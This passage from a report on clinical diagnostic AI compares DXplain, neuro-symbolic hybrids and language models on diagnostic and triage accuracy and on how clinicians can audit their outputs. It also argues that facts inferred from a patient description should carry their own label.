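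DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, and the researchers could often find out why the program had missed one. The profile of one blood disorder lacked a relevant finding. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the program counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. An expert can correct both entries, but a language model has no single entry to correct.

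The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis for 27 patients, and at least one language model listed it for six of the other nine. Together the systems listed it for 33 of the 36, though a doctor would have had to consider several long lists. Feldman and colleagues suggest having a language model extract the findings for DXplain, which would remove much of the data entry. Their preliminary work was promising, but they did not test the combined system in this study.

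### Newer language models without rules

Models newer than ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 have done well on some written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage* tested three models from 2025 on 40 eye emergencies. Claude Opus 4.1 diagnosed 87.5% of them correctly, ChatGPT-5 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%. Models did less well on AbductionBench's published medical cases, which cover a wider range of diseases.

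Models' explanations can be much worse than such scores suggest. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed models' explanations of heart tracings and judged 57.5% of GPT-4o's and 54.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's completely incorrect. Reading images is a different task from reasoning about written findings, so these rates may not apply to the eye cases.

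Some systems produce no explanation. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that only assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best results were 72.1% correct on 233 synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm on 10,000 real ones. The models were more useful for recognizing emergencies early. With a 5% error margin, the best one could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users, and the rest would continue with the usual questions. Bontrup concludes that such models should not replace triage programs but could shorten the assessment.

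### Are the results comparable?

Some studies compare a hybrid with a language model on the same cases, but none has yet compared two of these hybrids with each other or with DXplain. McCoy diagnosed three diseases from lists of symptoms, while αNeSy-CTM made yes-or-no decisions about trials, so a score of 95% on the first task does not show how the system would do on the second.

The comparison models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. Newer models might do better without rules, but they might also improve the hybrids by making fewer mistakes when they extract facts or write formulas. A fair test would give the same records to DXplain, the diagnostic hybrids and a current language model, then remove the same findings from each record and repeat it. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds a similar gap in the evidence for clinical AI systems that plan and use tools. Most of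 that evidence comes from technical validation and proofs of concept, with little prospective testing in routine care.

The designs differ more clearly in what a clinician can audit:

| Design | What a clinician can check | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy | Each rule against the medical text, and each step from symptoms to disease | Whether the rules omit a disease that matters |
| Fan and colleagues' system | Extracted facts against the notes, rules, and changes between versions | Whether the weights are right |
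| αNeSy-CTM | Each formula against the record and the trial's criteria | Facts that the model failed to infer |
| Syncope tree | The path to a prediction | How the language models affected the training data |
| DXplain | The findings that support a diagnosis | The judgments behind the disease profiles |
| Language model alone | Claims in its written reasoning | Whether that reasoning produced the answer |

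### Marking inferred facts

An audit of this kind is unreliable if inferred facts look like recorded ones. αNeSy-CTM's instructions include sample formulas for a 52-year-old man, which list him as not pregnant under the patient's "known values", although the description doesn't mention pregnancy. That inference is safe, but the one about the shopper's ECOG status is less so, because a man who can shop but can't work may have a status of 2. The difference doesn't matter for a trial that requires at least 3, but the inferred value would wrongly exclude him from a trial that requires exactly 2, even though the solver's derivation would be valid.

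Qu and colleagues recommend attaching evidence to each hypothesis. For the shopper, the record that goes to the solver could look like this:

| Fact | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Age is 63 | Recorded | Stated in the description |
| ECOG status is 0 or 1 | Inferred | Walks independently and can shop for groceries |
| Platelet count | Unknown | No test result |

FDA guidance recommends that software flag missing data. An inferred value hides that data is missing, so it needs its own label, which should also appear in the verdict. The Z3 solver can identify which formulas contradict each other, so the system could return "ineligible, assuming that his ECOG status is 0 or 1". It could also rerun the solver without the inferred facts. If this changes the verdict, someone should confirm those facts with the patient or the doctor before acting on it.

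If anyone copies the fact into the patient's record, the label has to go with it. Otherwise the next program or doctor will treat the inferred status as a clinical assessment. If a doctor later examines the man and records a status of 2, the system should withdraw the value it inferred and check every trial decision that relied on it.
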